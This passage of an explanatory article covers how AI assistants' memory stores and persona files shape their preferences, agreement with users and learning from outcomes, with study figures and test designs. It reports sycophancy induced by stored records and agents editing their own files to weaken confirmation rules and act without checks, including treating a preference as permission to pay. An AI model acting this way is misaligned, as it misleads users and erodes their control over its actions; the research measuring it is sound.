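OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps much of this material in separate text files, so a tester can remove one and keep the others. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists AGENTS.md for core instructions, USER.md for the user profile, IDENTITY.md and SOUL.md for the agent's identity and style, and MEMORY.md for long-term memory. A file's name is only a rough guide to where its contents came from. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary conversations led to edits in AGENTS.md, so even OpenClaw's core instructions can change through use.

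An identity file may contain preferences before the agent has done anything. A sample SOUL.md in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and describes the agent as loving exploration and getting bored easily. If an agent with this file explores instead of waiting, it is following a description that came with the software. That sample is read-only, but in *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that modify themselves, an agent may edit its own copy of its persona files. Only a human can publish changes to the shared version, so a tester can compare the two versions to see what changed during use.

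### How a note can turn one choice into a preference

Suppose the travel assistant opens an itinerary first one morning by chance, then writes "I prefer planning itineraries" in its memory store. The next morning it reads the note, picks an itinerary again and writes another note. Months later the store contains dozens of these notes, and the assistant starts with itineraries almost every day.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. The store starts with one note in favour of itineraries and one in favour of receipts. Each morning the assistant follows a note picked at random, then adds a note in favour of the task it chose. If *x* of the *n* notes favour itineraries, then

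P(itineraries next) = *x*/*n*

Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. After 100 mornings, the assistant is equally likely to have chosen the itinerary any number of times from 0 to 100, so the chance that it has picked one of the tasks at least 75 times is 52/101, or 51%. An assistant that chose at random without notes would do this less than once in a million tries.

Real assistants read several notes at once and don't write one after every choice, so these figures are only an illustration. But the model is the basis for a useful test, in which the tester starts ten copies from the same week-0 store and gives them the same work. If some copies drift towards itineraries and others towards receipts, the notes are probably amplifying chance. If all ten drift the same way, the drift probably has a shared cause, such as training or the user's requests.

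Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MicroVerse*, placed 25 agents, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent had two profiles describing itself, a fixed original and a current version that it could revise once the total importance of its new memories reached a threshold. Five agents revised their profiles when the threshold was 40, two when it was 80, and one when it was 150. There was only one run at each setting, but the direction makes sense, since a lower threshold gives agents more occasions to revise.

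In a separate set of nine runs, the agents added 111 moral rules to their profiles, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues warn that such edits don't show that the model has acquired a lasting value or changed its actions. The prompt showed each agent both profiles and asked whether it had changed, which may have encouraged it to say yes. The researchers also hadn't yet run the simulation without assigned personas, so they couldn't tell whether the new rules came from events in the simulation or from the model's training.

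### Removing one source at a time

To find the source of a preference, the tester saves copies of the travel assistant's store at weeks 0, 4 and 12 and runs the same paired choices with each copy. Running all three tests on the same day with the same model version rules out a model update as the cause of any difference. The tester then repeats the week-12 test without the store, with another user's store, and with only the self-descriptions removed.

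The table gives invented results for how often the assistant picks itineraries over receipts, assuming the other user's store mentions neither task.

| Source of the preference | Week 0 | Week 4 | Week 12 | Store removed | Another user's store | Self-descriptions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or standing instructions | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| User profile | 55% | 70% | 80% | 55% | 55% | 80% |
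| Self-written notes | 55% | 70% | 80% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| The presence of any records at all | 55% | 70% | 80% | 55% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure is based on 200 trials, so the 95% confidence interval for the rise from 55% to 80% is about 16 to 34 points, and chance is unlikely to explain it. These tests can't separate the effects of training from those of standing instructions. That requires another run with the instructions removed or reversed.

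Results will often be mixed. If the share falls from 80% to 62% without the self-descriptions and to 55% without the whole store, the self-descriptions seem to account for 18 of the 25 points. That calculation fails if other records support the same choice. Suppose the profile contains the user's wish for itineraries first and a note contains the assistant's liking for them. Either record alone might keep the share at 80%, so removing the note would change nothing. The tester should also run the choices with only the self-descriptions in the store.

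A self-description can also influence other records. "I prefer itineraries" may lead to an entry such as "morning routine: itineraries, then receipts", which a search for self-descriptions would miss. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring an assistant's original self-description also restores its character. He replaced a description of a careful assistant with one of a quick, decisive assistant, let memories accumulate, then put the original description back and kept the memories. A judge model scored how strongly the replies showed the quick, decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the original description returned. The share of the shift that remained was

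(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Tallam takes this as evidence that restoring an agent's visible identity does not necessarily restore its behaviour. But the memories came from interactions in which the user repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence, so they may have preserved the user's wishes rather than the assistant's earlier self-description. A condition that accumulated the same memories under the original description would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. The experiment shows that restoring a self-description may not be enough to restore behaviour, but it used only five tasks and one family of models, so the figure of two-thirds may not apply elsewhere.

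*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more frequent check for drift. The software repeatedly asks the assistant the same set of questions, computes a fingerprint of the answers and raises an alarm if the fingerprint differs too much from the baseline. For preferences, comparing choices is safer than comparing text, because an assistant can reword an answer and still choose the same thing.

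### Whether stated priorities govern choices

An assistant can also have a stored self-description and ignore it when it acts. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) introduces PAI-Bench, a benchmark that tests for this. Zhao and Zhao gave each fresh assistant a stored identity with a name, a mission, a ranking of values and rules for changing any of these. They ran 32 tests in separate conversations for each combination of 16 identities and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, collecting 1,536 responses.

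In the behaviour tests, the assistant chose between lawful, equally feasible actions, and the right choice depended on the values or working habits in its identity. Some identities came in pairs with opposite correct answers to the same question, so a model that always made the same choice couldn't get both right. In the update tests, the assistant had to adopt changes marked as coming from the system, reject changes requested in a user's message, and keep the accepted changes in later conversations.

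Each cell gives the average for eight fully synthetic identities, then for eight identities that combined traits of several dead public figures:

| Test in PAI-Bench | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the identity | 75.9 / 79.9 | 71.4 / 77.7 | 77.7 / 79.0 |
| Acting on its values and habits | 56.2 / 65.6 | 56.8 / 55.7 | 79.7 / 83.3 |
| Resisting false claims about it | 57.0 / 53.1 | 55.5 / 60.2 | 65.6 / 70.3 |
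| Handling updates | 85.2 / 67.2 | 61.7 / 51.6 | 89.1 / 73.4 |

The three models recalled their identities about equally well, but Sol scored much higher at acting on them. A recall test would not have shown that difference. Even if the travel assistant can repeat that it puts safe connections ahead of cheap fares, a tester still has to check which flight it books.

These are average grades from another model, GPT-6 Astra, on a scale from 0 to 100, not percentages of correct choices. When Claude Opus 5 graded the same answers for the synthetic identities, its overall average was 12.5 points lower, and the two judges gave the same grade only 48% of the time. Each condition also had only one response, so the benchmark is better evidence of a difference between recall and action than of how the models rank.

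Another weakness of the update scores is that authorised changes always arrived in system messages and unauthorised ones in user messages, so a model could score well by trusting every system message without checking who had the authority to make the change. And because the researchers installed the identities, PAI-Bench tests whether an assistant keeps and follows the priorities it was given, not whether it forms new ones through use.

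Zhao and Zhao also found that self-portraits leave things out. Each identity included the name of a "direct parent", the identity that came before it. All 48 responses contained this name when the researchers asked for it, but only 1 of 48 did when they asked for a four-sentence self-description. Similarly, the travel assistant's store may still contain an entry about itineraries even if the assistant doesn't mention them when describing itself.

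### Records that make an assistant agree

Stored records can change an assistant's opinions as well as its choice of tasks. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with its user rather than answering accurately.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated short conversations in which a user expressed a scientific or medical misconception, or a moral rule that would justify a wrong action. They then gave models a related question, along with either the whole conversation or the records that a commercial memory product had extracted from it. They took the questions a model answered correctly without any context and counted how often its answer changed to the one the user's view supported. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

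| What the model received with the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Records from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Records from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Records from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The length of the history can't explain the increase, because the records were shorter than the conversations. Mem0 supplied an average of 47 tokens per moral question. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. In a further test on the moral questions, Mem0's rate was 43.7% when the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user and 42.1% when it had criticised her. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism.

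The travel assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose the user says that 35 minutes is plenty for a connection, the assistant explains why it isn't, and the store keeps only "considers 35 minutes enough". At the next booking, the model receives the user's opinion without the assistant's explanation.

The moral results may partly reflect a misunderstanding, because a model given the user's moral rule may take the question to be about what that user would approve of. The models followed the records whether or not they were true. When the stored claim was correct, 72% to 87% of initially wrong moral answers became right.

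Giving a model the full history is not always safe either. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the small model Qwen3-8B followed a misleading memory on 27% of factual questions without the earlier dialogue and on 45% with all of it. In a pilot, the researchers added a familiar but false belief to each question, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. This raised the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 24.3% to 52.3%.

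Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report the most dramatic figures. The median of 18 models failed about 97% of their sycophancy tests. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, however, and they counted a test as failed if any of three replies was bad. GPT-5.2 did best, with 59%. If every test was equally risky, that corresponds to a failure rate of about 26% per reply, since

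1 − (1 − 0.257)³ = 0.59

If the same tests failed every time, the rate per reply would be 59%. The true rate lies somewhere between. Turning memory off substantially reduced the failures, so the stored beliefs contributed, but the benchmark doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter the problem. The models also predate summer 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Preferences applied too widely

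Over-personalisation occurs when an assistant applies something about the user where it doesn't belong. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who likes concise writing. That preference shouldn't lead the assistant to leave required details out of a team report.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with memories from one part of a user's life and questions about another. Failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, again on cases chosen to be difficult. When the researchers swapped memories between users, as a tester could do with the travel assistant's store, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Most of the problem therefore came from the content of particular memories rather than from the extra text.

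Stricter retrieval reduced these failures but also removed useful memories. When the required similarity between a memory and the question rose from 0% to 60%, the average failure rate from misplaced memories fell from 50% to 0%, and the rate from sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But at 60% the assistant had almost no usable memory, and failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Instructions that distinguished relevant memories from irrelevant ones, and warned the model against treating the user's opinions as facts, balanced these problems better.

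### When a liking becomes a permission

An assistant can also come to treat a user's preference as permission to act. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently set the default options when an agent uses a tool. For example, an agent could come to treat a preference for fast checkout as a reason to skip confirmation. The original record may be accurate and the inference still wrong, since someone can want fewer screens and still want to approve every payment.

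*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a shopping agent that finds a discounted wide-toed shoe for a customer who dislikes narrow ones. Whether it should buy the shoe without asking also depends on the price, the quality of the product information, the chance to return it, and whether the claimed urgency is credible. The paper cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

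Xu and colleagues tested whether routine use can widen permissions in this way. They ran everyday conversations of 24 turns through OpenClaw with four different models, then examined the edits to its stored files. They looked for weaker confirmation rules, wider use of tools and more action without checks, and rated each from 0 to 3. The score for one file was

weight × (confirmation + tools + autonomy) / 3

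with a weight of 3 for core files such as MEMORY.md and lower weights for the others. An edit to MEMORY.md rated 2 for confirmation, 0 for tools and 2 for autonomy would score 4. The average total for a routine conversation was 3.90 with Grok 4.20, 4.52 with Kimi K2.5, 5.47 with GPT-5.4 and 6.66 with MiniMax M2.7. Conversations that included deliberate tampering with memory scored about the same.

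The conversations were synthetic, but others that Xu and colleagues built from real chats also led to risky edits, though with lower scores. In a sample of edits checked by people, the scoring caught most of those they considered risky but often flagged minor ones too. The larger limitation is that the researchers scored what the assistant wrote down, not what it later did. An automatic check that undid risky edits brought the scores close to zero, but it also undid roughly half of the harmless ones. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits.

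To test how records affect later actions, someone could ask the travel assistant at weeks 0, 4 and 12 to book a cheap refundable fare and an expensive non-refundable one, and record whether it asks before paying. If it stops asking by week 12 but starts again when the tester removes its stored records, those records have weakened the confirmation step. The tester can then remove entries one at a time to find the one responsible. The user's approval of twelve earlier bookings doesn't permit the assistant to make a thirteenth without asking, unless she has said it does.

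### Forming a preference, copying the user or making an error

Suppose the tests show that the travel assistant now starts with itineraries because of its records. If it switches to receipts when the tester changes "wants itineraries first" to "wants receipts first" in those records, it is following the user's wishes, and calling this the assistant's own preference would be misleading.

The tester can check whether the assistant has formed a preference of its own by offering a choice of practice tasks that don't affect the user and telling it that either will do. If it still picks itineraries when the wording and order change, and again some weeks later, it may have formed a preference through use. A preference that began with the user can still be the assistant's own, because people also pick up tastes from those around them. But if the user's sister asks for receipts first and the assistant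 starts with itineraries anyway, it is making an error, even if it does so consistently.

Preferences that depend on self-written notes are harder to classify. If an assistant reads "I prefer itineraries" in its notes and picks one, and this disposition is stable, it is reasonable to call it a preference of the whole system. The memory store is part of the assistant, and people's preferences depend on their memories too, although one could object that the assistant is only obeying an instruction. It would be wrong to attribute the preference to the model, because the same model with an empty store wouldn't show it.

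How the preference arose is a separate question, and the answer depends on the note's history. If the assistant chose itineraries for weeks before writing the note, the note records an existing tendency and may strengthen it. If the note followed one chance choice, writing and rereading it created the preference, and "it grew to like itineraries through experience" would overstate the role of the work itself. If a developer typed the note, or the model invented the history it describes, the assistant didn't form the preference through use. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) similarly distinguishes between behaviour that comes from an agent's recorded history and plausible improvisation from a description of its persona. An agent that looks up its records well can still fail that test.

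Changes in factual judgement need a different standard. Whether 35 minutes is long enough for a connection is a question of fact, so an assistant that comes to agree with the user's mistaken estimate has become less accurate. Choosing longer connections after the missed flight may be an improvement, but a tester would have to compare how the assistant's later bookings turn out.

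## Testing whether the assistant learns from outcomes

After the missed connection, the travel assistant could change in four ways. It could store the outcome, for example as "missed the onward flight after a 35-minute connection". It could repeat what worked, such as booking the 90-minute Frankfurt connection that went well in May. It could draw a general lesson, such as allowing more time wherever passengers clear passport control, and apply it at an airport it has never used before. Or its provider could use the outcome to change the model's weights.

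Storing an outcome does not by itself improve an assistant's work, and repeating a success helps only with tasks that closely resemble the old one. A tester therefore has to set new tasks and check whether any improvement came from the stored outcomes. After twelve weeks of booking trips, the assistant has also stored airport codes, the user's usual hotels and the quirks of the booking site. This information would help it even if it never found out how any trip went.

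### The main methods and how to undo them

Reflexion, a 2023 method, popularized written reflection. After a failed attempt, the model writes a diagnosis and reads it before trying again. Only the text in the context window changes, so deleting the reflection undoes the effect. Because the model retries the same task, a better result could mean only that it has ruled out one wrong answer.

Other systems store procedures. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* defines a skill as a reusable procedure, with adjustable inputs, that covers planning, the order of tool calls, checks and recovery from errors. Agent Workflow Memory, from 2024, extracts such procedures from past web sessions and applies them in new ones. The travel assistant might save the steps for booking a refundable fare. Deleting the procedure stops further use but doesn't cancel bookings already made. Ding and colleagues also warn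 of "skill drift", in which a procedure that was correct when the agent saved it becomes wrong because the environment changes. Most skill libraries don't retest a procedure before running it, so if the booking site moved its refund option, the assistant might keep buying the wrong fare.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, turn both successes and failures into general advice:

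1. Before a task, the software finds the most similar past attempts and adds their lessons to the model's instructions.
2. After the task, a model reads the transcript and judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
3. The model then writes lessons. A success yields strategies and a failure yields warnings.
4. The software adds each lesson to the store with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself.

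This process doesn't rewrite old lessons, so someone can delete a bad one. But the bad lesson may already have shaped later attempts, and the lessons from those attempts would remain.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025) keeps its advice in a long "playbook" of detailed tips and code. It describes a problem called context collapse, in which a model that rewrites all its accumulated advice at every step may compress it into a short summary and lose most of the useful detail. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent improve the procedure that builds the advice, and reports needing about a fifth as many practice runs as ACE. It also tests moving the advice from a strong model to a weaker one, which is possible because the advice is stored as text outside the model.

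Test-time training adjusts a model's weights while it is in use, for example by training on stored examples that resemble the current problem. Knowledge editing rewrites particular facts in the weights. According to Ding and colleagues, large numbers of these edits make a model forget other things, first gradually and then catastrophically, and an edit leaves no trace of the fact it replaced. They cite a benchmark of long interactions in which an external memory did better than weight updates.

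| Method | What changes after an outcome | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reflection | A diagnosis that the model reads before its next attempt | Deleting the reflection |
| Stored skill or workflow | A procedure the assistant can run again | Deleting the procedure, though its past actions remain |
| ReasoningBank | A growing list of strategies and warnings | Deleting the lesson and any later ones that grew out of it |
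| ACE playbook | A long document of advice | Restoring an earlier version |
| Weight update | The model itself | Restoring a saved copy of the weights; wiping the memory store has no effect |

Ding and colleagues propose that adaptation should count as a net benefit only if the system can find, disable and reverse the particular update that later caused a failure. This is a sensible requirement for a product, but it doesn't test learning, because an assistant could improve a great deal without being able to reverse any of its updates.

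### Four versions of the assistant

Suppose the travel assistant plans 200 trips and the tester records how each one turned out. The tester then builds four versions of the assistant with the same model and standing instructions:

- *No store.* The assistant has no records of the trips.
- *Raw transcripts.* It can read what happened on the trips, including the outcomes, but nobody has drawn lessons from them.
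- *Lessons from true outcomes.* A model has read the transcripts with the real outcomes and written advice.
- *Lessons from shuffled outcomes.* The same model has written advice under the same instructions, but the tester first dealt the outcomes out at random among the trips.

All four versions then attempt the same new tasks in new conversations, and none of them may add records during the test.

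Shuffling the outcomes among the transcripts breaks only the link between what the assistant did and how it turned out. It preserves the number of successes and failures, the format of the lessons and everything else the model can pick up by reading the transcripts. If the assistant does better with raw transcripts than with no stored records, past records help. If it does better still with lessons written from the true outcomes, writing lessons helps as well. But to show that the assistant learned from outcomes, those lessons must also work better than lessons written from shuffled outcomes.

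Shuffling the outcome labels works only if the transcripts don't reveal the real outcomes. If the label reads "success" but the transcript ends with the user stranded in Munich, the model can ignore the label. The tester should therefore cut each transcript off before the outcome appears and supply the outcome separately. *MetaShare* (2026), which studies agents that share lessons about failures, describes a control of this type. The software swaps the descriptions of what the agents tried but keeps the position, heading, number and format of the failure records. If performance drops, the agent must have been using the match between an action and its result, because the amount of text is the same.

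The versions should also do equal amounts of work. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compared real feedback with placebo feedback on 138 new programming tasks. The placebo used the same template and number of rounds but assigned the detected faults to inputs at random. Both conditions used the same number of model calls, but a third condition, without feedback, used a different number. An assistant that reads stored lessons may also think for longer than one without a store, which could improve its answers whatever the lessons contain.

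The assistant can also do better with lessons from true outcomes than with lessons from shuffled ones because the shuffled lessons do harm. If shuffling happens to pair several direct flights with bad outcomes, the resulting lesson may be to avoid direct flights. The tester should therefore check that the assistant also does better with lessons from true outcomes than with no store. A fifth version, with lessons written from transcripts with the outcomes removed, would show more directly how much the true outcomes add.

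*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a failed call they have just seen in a raw transcript. They did this much less when the transcript showed a different failed call. The models were apparently copying text from their context window, even though it recorded a failure. If an assistant does poorly when given raw transcripts, the reason may therefore be copying rather than a lack of useful information in the transcripts.

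### How many tasks the test needs

In an invented example, three versions of an assistant each attempt the same 50 tasks. The assistant completes 30 with no store, 36 with lessons from true outcomes and 35 with lessons from shuffled outcomes. Lessons from true outcomes raise the completion rate by 12 percentage points, from 60% to 72%, but lessons from shuffled outcomes raise it by 10. Almost none of the gain came from the outcomes, so it would not justify a developer's claim that the assistant learns from experience.

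Even the 12 points could be chance. If the versions attempt separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/50 + 0.72 × 0.28/50) ≈ 0.094

or about 9 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to +30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 12 points at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.12² ≈ 240

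tasks per version. Detecting the 2-point difference between true and shuffled outcomes would take about 8,000. With 50 tasks, the tester can't rule out that outcomes help substantially, but has no evidence that they do.

Giving every version the same tasks makes the test much more efficient, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose the version with true outcomes completes 8 tasks that the version without a store fails, and fails 2 that it completes. The gain is still 6 tasks out of 50, but the standard error falls to

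√(8 + 2 − (8 − 2)²/50) / 50 ≈ 0.061

or about 6 points. If the two versions continue to disagree on one task in five, about 100 tasks are enough to detect the 12-point gain.

All 50 test tasks rely on the same set of lessons, so one unusually good or bad lesson can affect many results at once, and adding more tasks doesn't fix this. The tester should build several stores, each from a fresh run through the practice trips in a different order, and reshuffle the outcomes each time.

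### Evidence that experience helps

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of shopping, discussion and software websites. They compared it with the same models without memory:

| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |

With roughly 680 tasks, the 8.3-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agents also needed fewer steps. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the gain was 4.6 points for Flash and 3.4 for Pro.

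On the shopping tasks, Flash completed 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Lessons from successes alone therefore produced most of the improvement, and adding failures gained another 3.2 points, or about six tasks.

The second result concerns the model that judges each attempt, which was right 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated better and worse judges by flipping a share of the correct verdicts. Agents did about equally well with verdicts that were 70% to 90% accurate, and best with perfect ones. The researchers conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to noise, but errors in the verdicts would also have little effect on a system that made little use of them. Flipping the verdicts can't distinguish these explanations, because the transcripts still contain other signs of whether an attempt worked.

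*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing outcomes. GPT-6 Astra worked through eight series of 20 robot tasks, such as inserting pegs and collecting coffee beans, and revised its working memory as it went. It did each series twice, once with the official result shown after every attempt and once without. The mean score was 84.4 with results and 77.8 without. In the coffee-bean series, the success rate was 50% with results and 35% without, a difference of three attempts.

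The same paper compares the last five attempts of some series with a version that had task instructions but no working memory of earlier attempts. The mean scores were 71.2 for that version, 90.0 with a memory written without official results, and 98.0 with a memory written using them. Of the 26.8-point improvement, 18.8 points appeared without the official results. The agent could presumably still see whether a peg had gone in, so part of those 18.8 points may also be learning from outcomes. The four tasks that required the most precision had the same average success rate, 52.5%, with and without the official results, and two of them went better without them. One run per condition is too few to tell whether those differences are real.

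### Benchmarks of learning from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks in which agents can improve by discovering something about their environment that the model couldn't have learned in training. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Tables and columns have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

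The benchmark compares each system's average reward when it keeps its state from one question to the next with its reward when it starts every question afresh. It expresses the difference as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (*r* with state − *r* without state) / (*r* maximum − *r* without state)

The best of the systems in the study achieved 25.4%. These are some of the results:

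| What carries over between questions | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Conversation in Claude Code, which condenses it when it grows long | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes that the model rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Records selected by Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
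| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for the ACE playbook, which cost over three times as much as full history with the same model and gained less than half as much. The support is weaker for Mem0, whose gain was practically the same as that of full history. A large gain also doesn't guarantee good performance. The notes raised Sonnet 4.6's score considerably, but it started so low that six systems with GPT-5.4 or Gemini models still earned more reward.

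This measure can't separate gains due to outcomes from gains due to other experience. Applied to the invented travel test, with a maximum of 100%, it gives a gain of 30% for lessons from true outcomes and 25% for lessons from shuffled ones. An agent may learn something useful, such as how a database stores prices, by reading the tables rather than by finding out that an earlier answer was wrong. The benchmark supports the claim that some assistants improve with experience. Adding a version with shuffled feedback would test the narrower claim that they learn from outcomes.

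*MemoryBench* (2025) studies one kind of outcome, user feedback, and finds that memory systems use it poorly. A language model played the user, which the paper acknowledges may bias the results.

### When memory loses to no memory

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, compared raw transcripts with systems that turn them into lessons or workflows. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the success rates included these:

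| Model | No memory | All transcripts | ACE playbook | Agent Workflow Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 81% | 60% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% |

Transcripts did best in every row. Haiku did worse with the playbook than with no memory, and so did GPT-5 mini with the workflows. Without the column for transcripts, GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 54% to 79% would look like a success for playbooks, although it scored 11 points lower with the condensed experience than with the transcripts. In AppWorld, however, which simulates everyday apps, Haiku did better with the playbook (74%) than with all the transcripts (66%).

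More experience can also make an assistant perform worse. When Agent Workflow Memory built its workflows from 8 shopping sessions, the agent completed 64% of new shopping tasks. With workflows from 128 sessions it completed 20%, the same as with no memory. One stored workflow kept sending the agent to the next page of results when it should have bought the product, and removing that workflow raised the success rate. Removing individual lessons is a useful check for the travel assistant too, because one lesson can cause most of the harm, and the average effect of the whole store may not show this.

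Ding and colleagues describe another benchmark in which memory did harm. The harm did not show up in ordinary sequences of test tasks, only when the researchers controlled how often a new task could reuse old experience. A tester who includes only trips similar to past ones will miss cases where an old lesson misleads the assistant.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar result in robots with a different kind of memory. Keeping a trained memory component switched on between attempts lowered a robot-control system's success rate from 18.4% to 10.2%, with a 95% interval for the loss of about 4 to 13 points. The paper also replaced stored memories in a task that requires remembering a colour. Substituting a memory of a different colour changed 14.2% of outcomes, but a memory of the same colour changed 13.1%, and the smallest possible numerical change to the memory changed 11.9%. The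 system was sensitive to any interference with its memory, so the changed outcomes don't show that it was using the stored colour. Someone who edits a lesson in a text-based assistant likewise needs to compare the edit with a rewording that keeps the meaning.

### Lessons that spread a mistake

One bad outcome may be weak evidence of whether a decision was good. If a tool has worked in 204 of its last 240 runs, its success rate is 85%, and one more failure lowers it to 84.6%. Switching to a tool that works 60% of the time would be a mistake, but a model that has to write a lesson after every failure may recommend it.

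*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 models and 256 invented situations. In each, an agent chose between two tools for a routine job such as sending invoices. The log showed that the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, the agent had used one of the tools, and the experimenter decided whether the run succeeded. The model wrote a lesson from that run using ReasoningBank's instructions. In a new session, the same model chose a tool after seeing the full log, the result of the earlier run, and either that lesson or another note.

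When the better tool failed by chance and the models had a lesson written from that failure, they chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. They did so in only 0.4% of cases when they had an irrelevant note or a lesson written as if the same run had succeeded. The lesson from the failure therefore led the models to act against the evidence available to them. A lucky success of the worse tool had no comparable effect.

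Most of the effect came from cases where the log had no note that failures were independent. In those cases, a recent failure might have meant that the tool was currently broken, so switching wasn't clearly wrong. The effect was smaller but still present when the log included such a note. Six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed the effect clearly. In the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, it was small or absent.

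These lessons changed behaviour because of an outcome, but they made it worse. A tester who only checked whether the travel assistant's choices changed after the missed flight could mistake a harmful change like this for learning. To count as learning, the new choices have to be better on average over many later trips.

Changing the instructions for how an agent writes lessons can reduce the problem. Nakayashiki added a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and the rate of bad choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. A single neutral instruction for both successes and failures, which allowed the agent to say that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%. However, all the failures in the experiment were due to chance, so it doesn't show whether these instructions would also make an assistant ignore a failure it should learn from.

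An assistant can also introduce errors when it judges its own work. If it mistakes a failure for a success, it may save the wrong method as a proven one, reuse it and approve the result again. Ding and colleagues call this the self-confirmation trap and describe a remedy in which separate models do the task, write the lesson and decide whether to keep it. At the accuracy that Ouyang and colleagues measured, about 27 of every 100 lessons would be based on a wrong verdict. Asawa and colleagues saw the consequences in their database task, where agents often kept an early false belief about the data despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

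### How rewriting damages good records

An assistant can lose useful knowledge even when every outcome it recorded was correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. They chose puzzles that the model could already solve every time without memory. After each puzzle, the model updated its lessons while able to see the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

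The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. Choosing puzzles this way favours the model without memory, which could explain the small drop after the first round but not the much larger fall between the first and the tenth.

To find the cause, they restricted what the model could do when it updated its lessons:

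| What the model could do | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Add, edit and delete lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete, but not edit | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call editing the most damaging step. Forbidding edits while still allowing deletion gained 20.8 points. But among the versions that could only add lessons, hiding the old ones gained nearly as much, 20.0 points. Old lessons seem to influence how the model interprets new evidence, so an early error can spread even without edits.

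The researchers also describe how the lessons went wrong. The model sometimes merged experiences that didn't belong together or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. The travel assistant would make the second mistake if it shortened "allow three hours where you have to collect your bags" to "allow three hours". When the model saw many similar puzzles, its lessons fitted those puzzles so closely that it failed on simple variations.

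More capable models had the same difficulty. In another experiment, coding agents had full control of their memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it:

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
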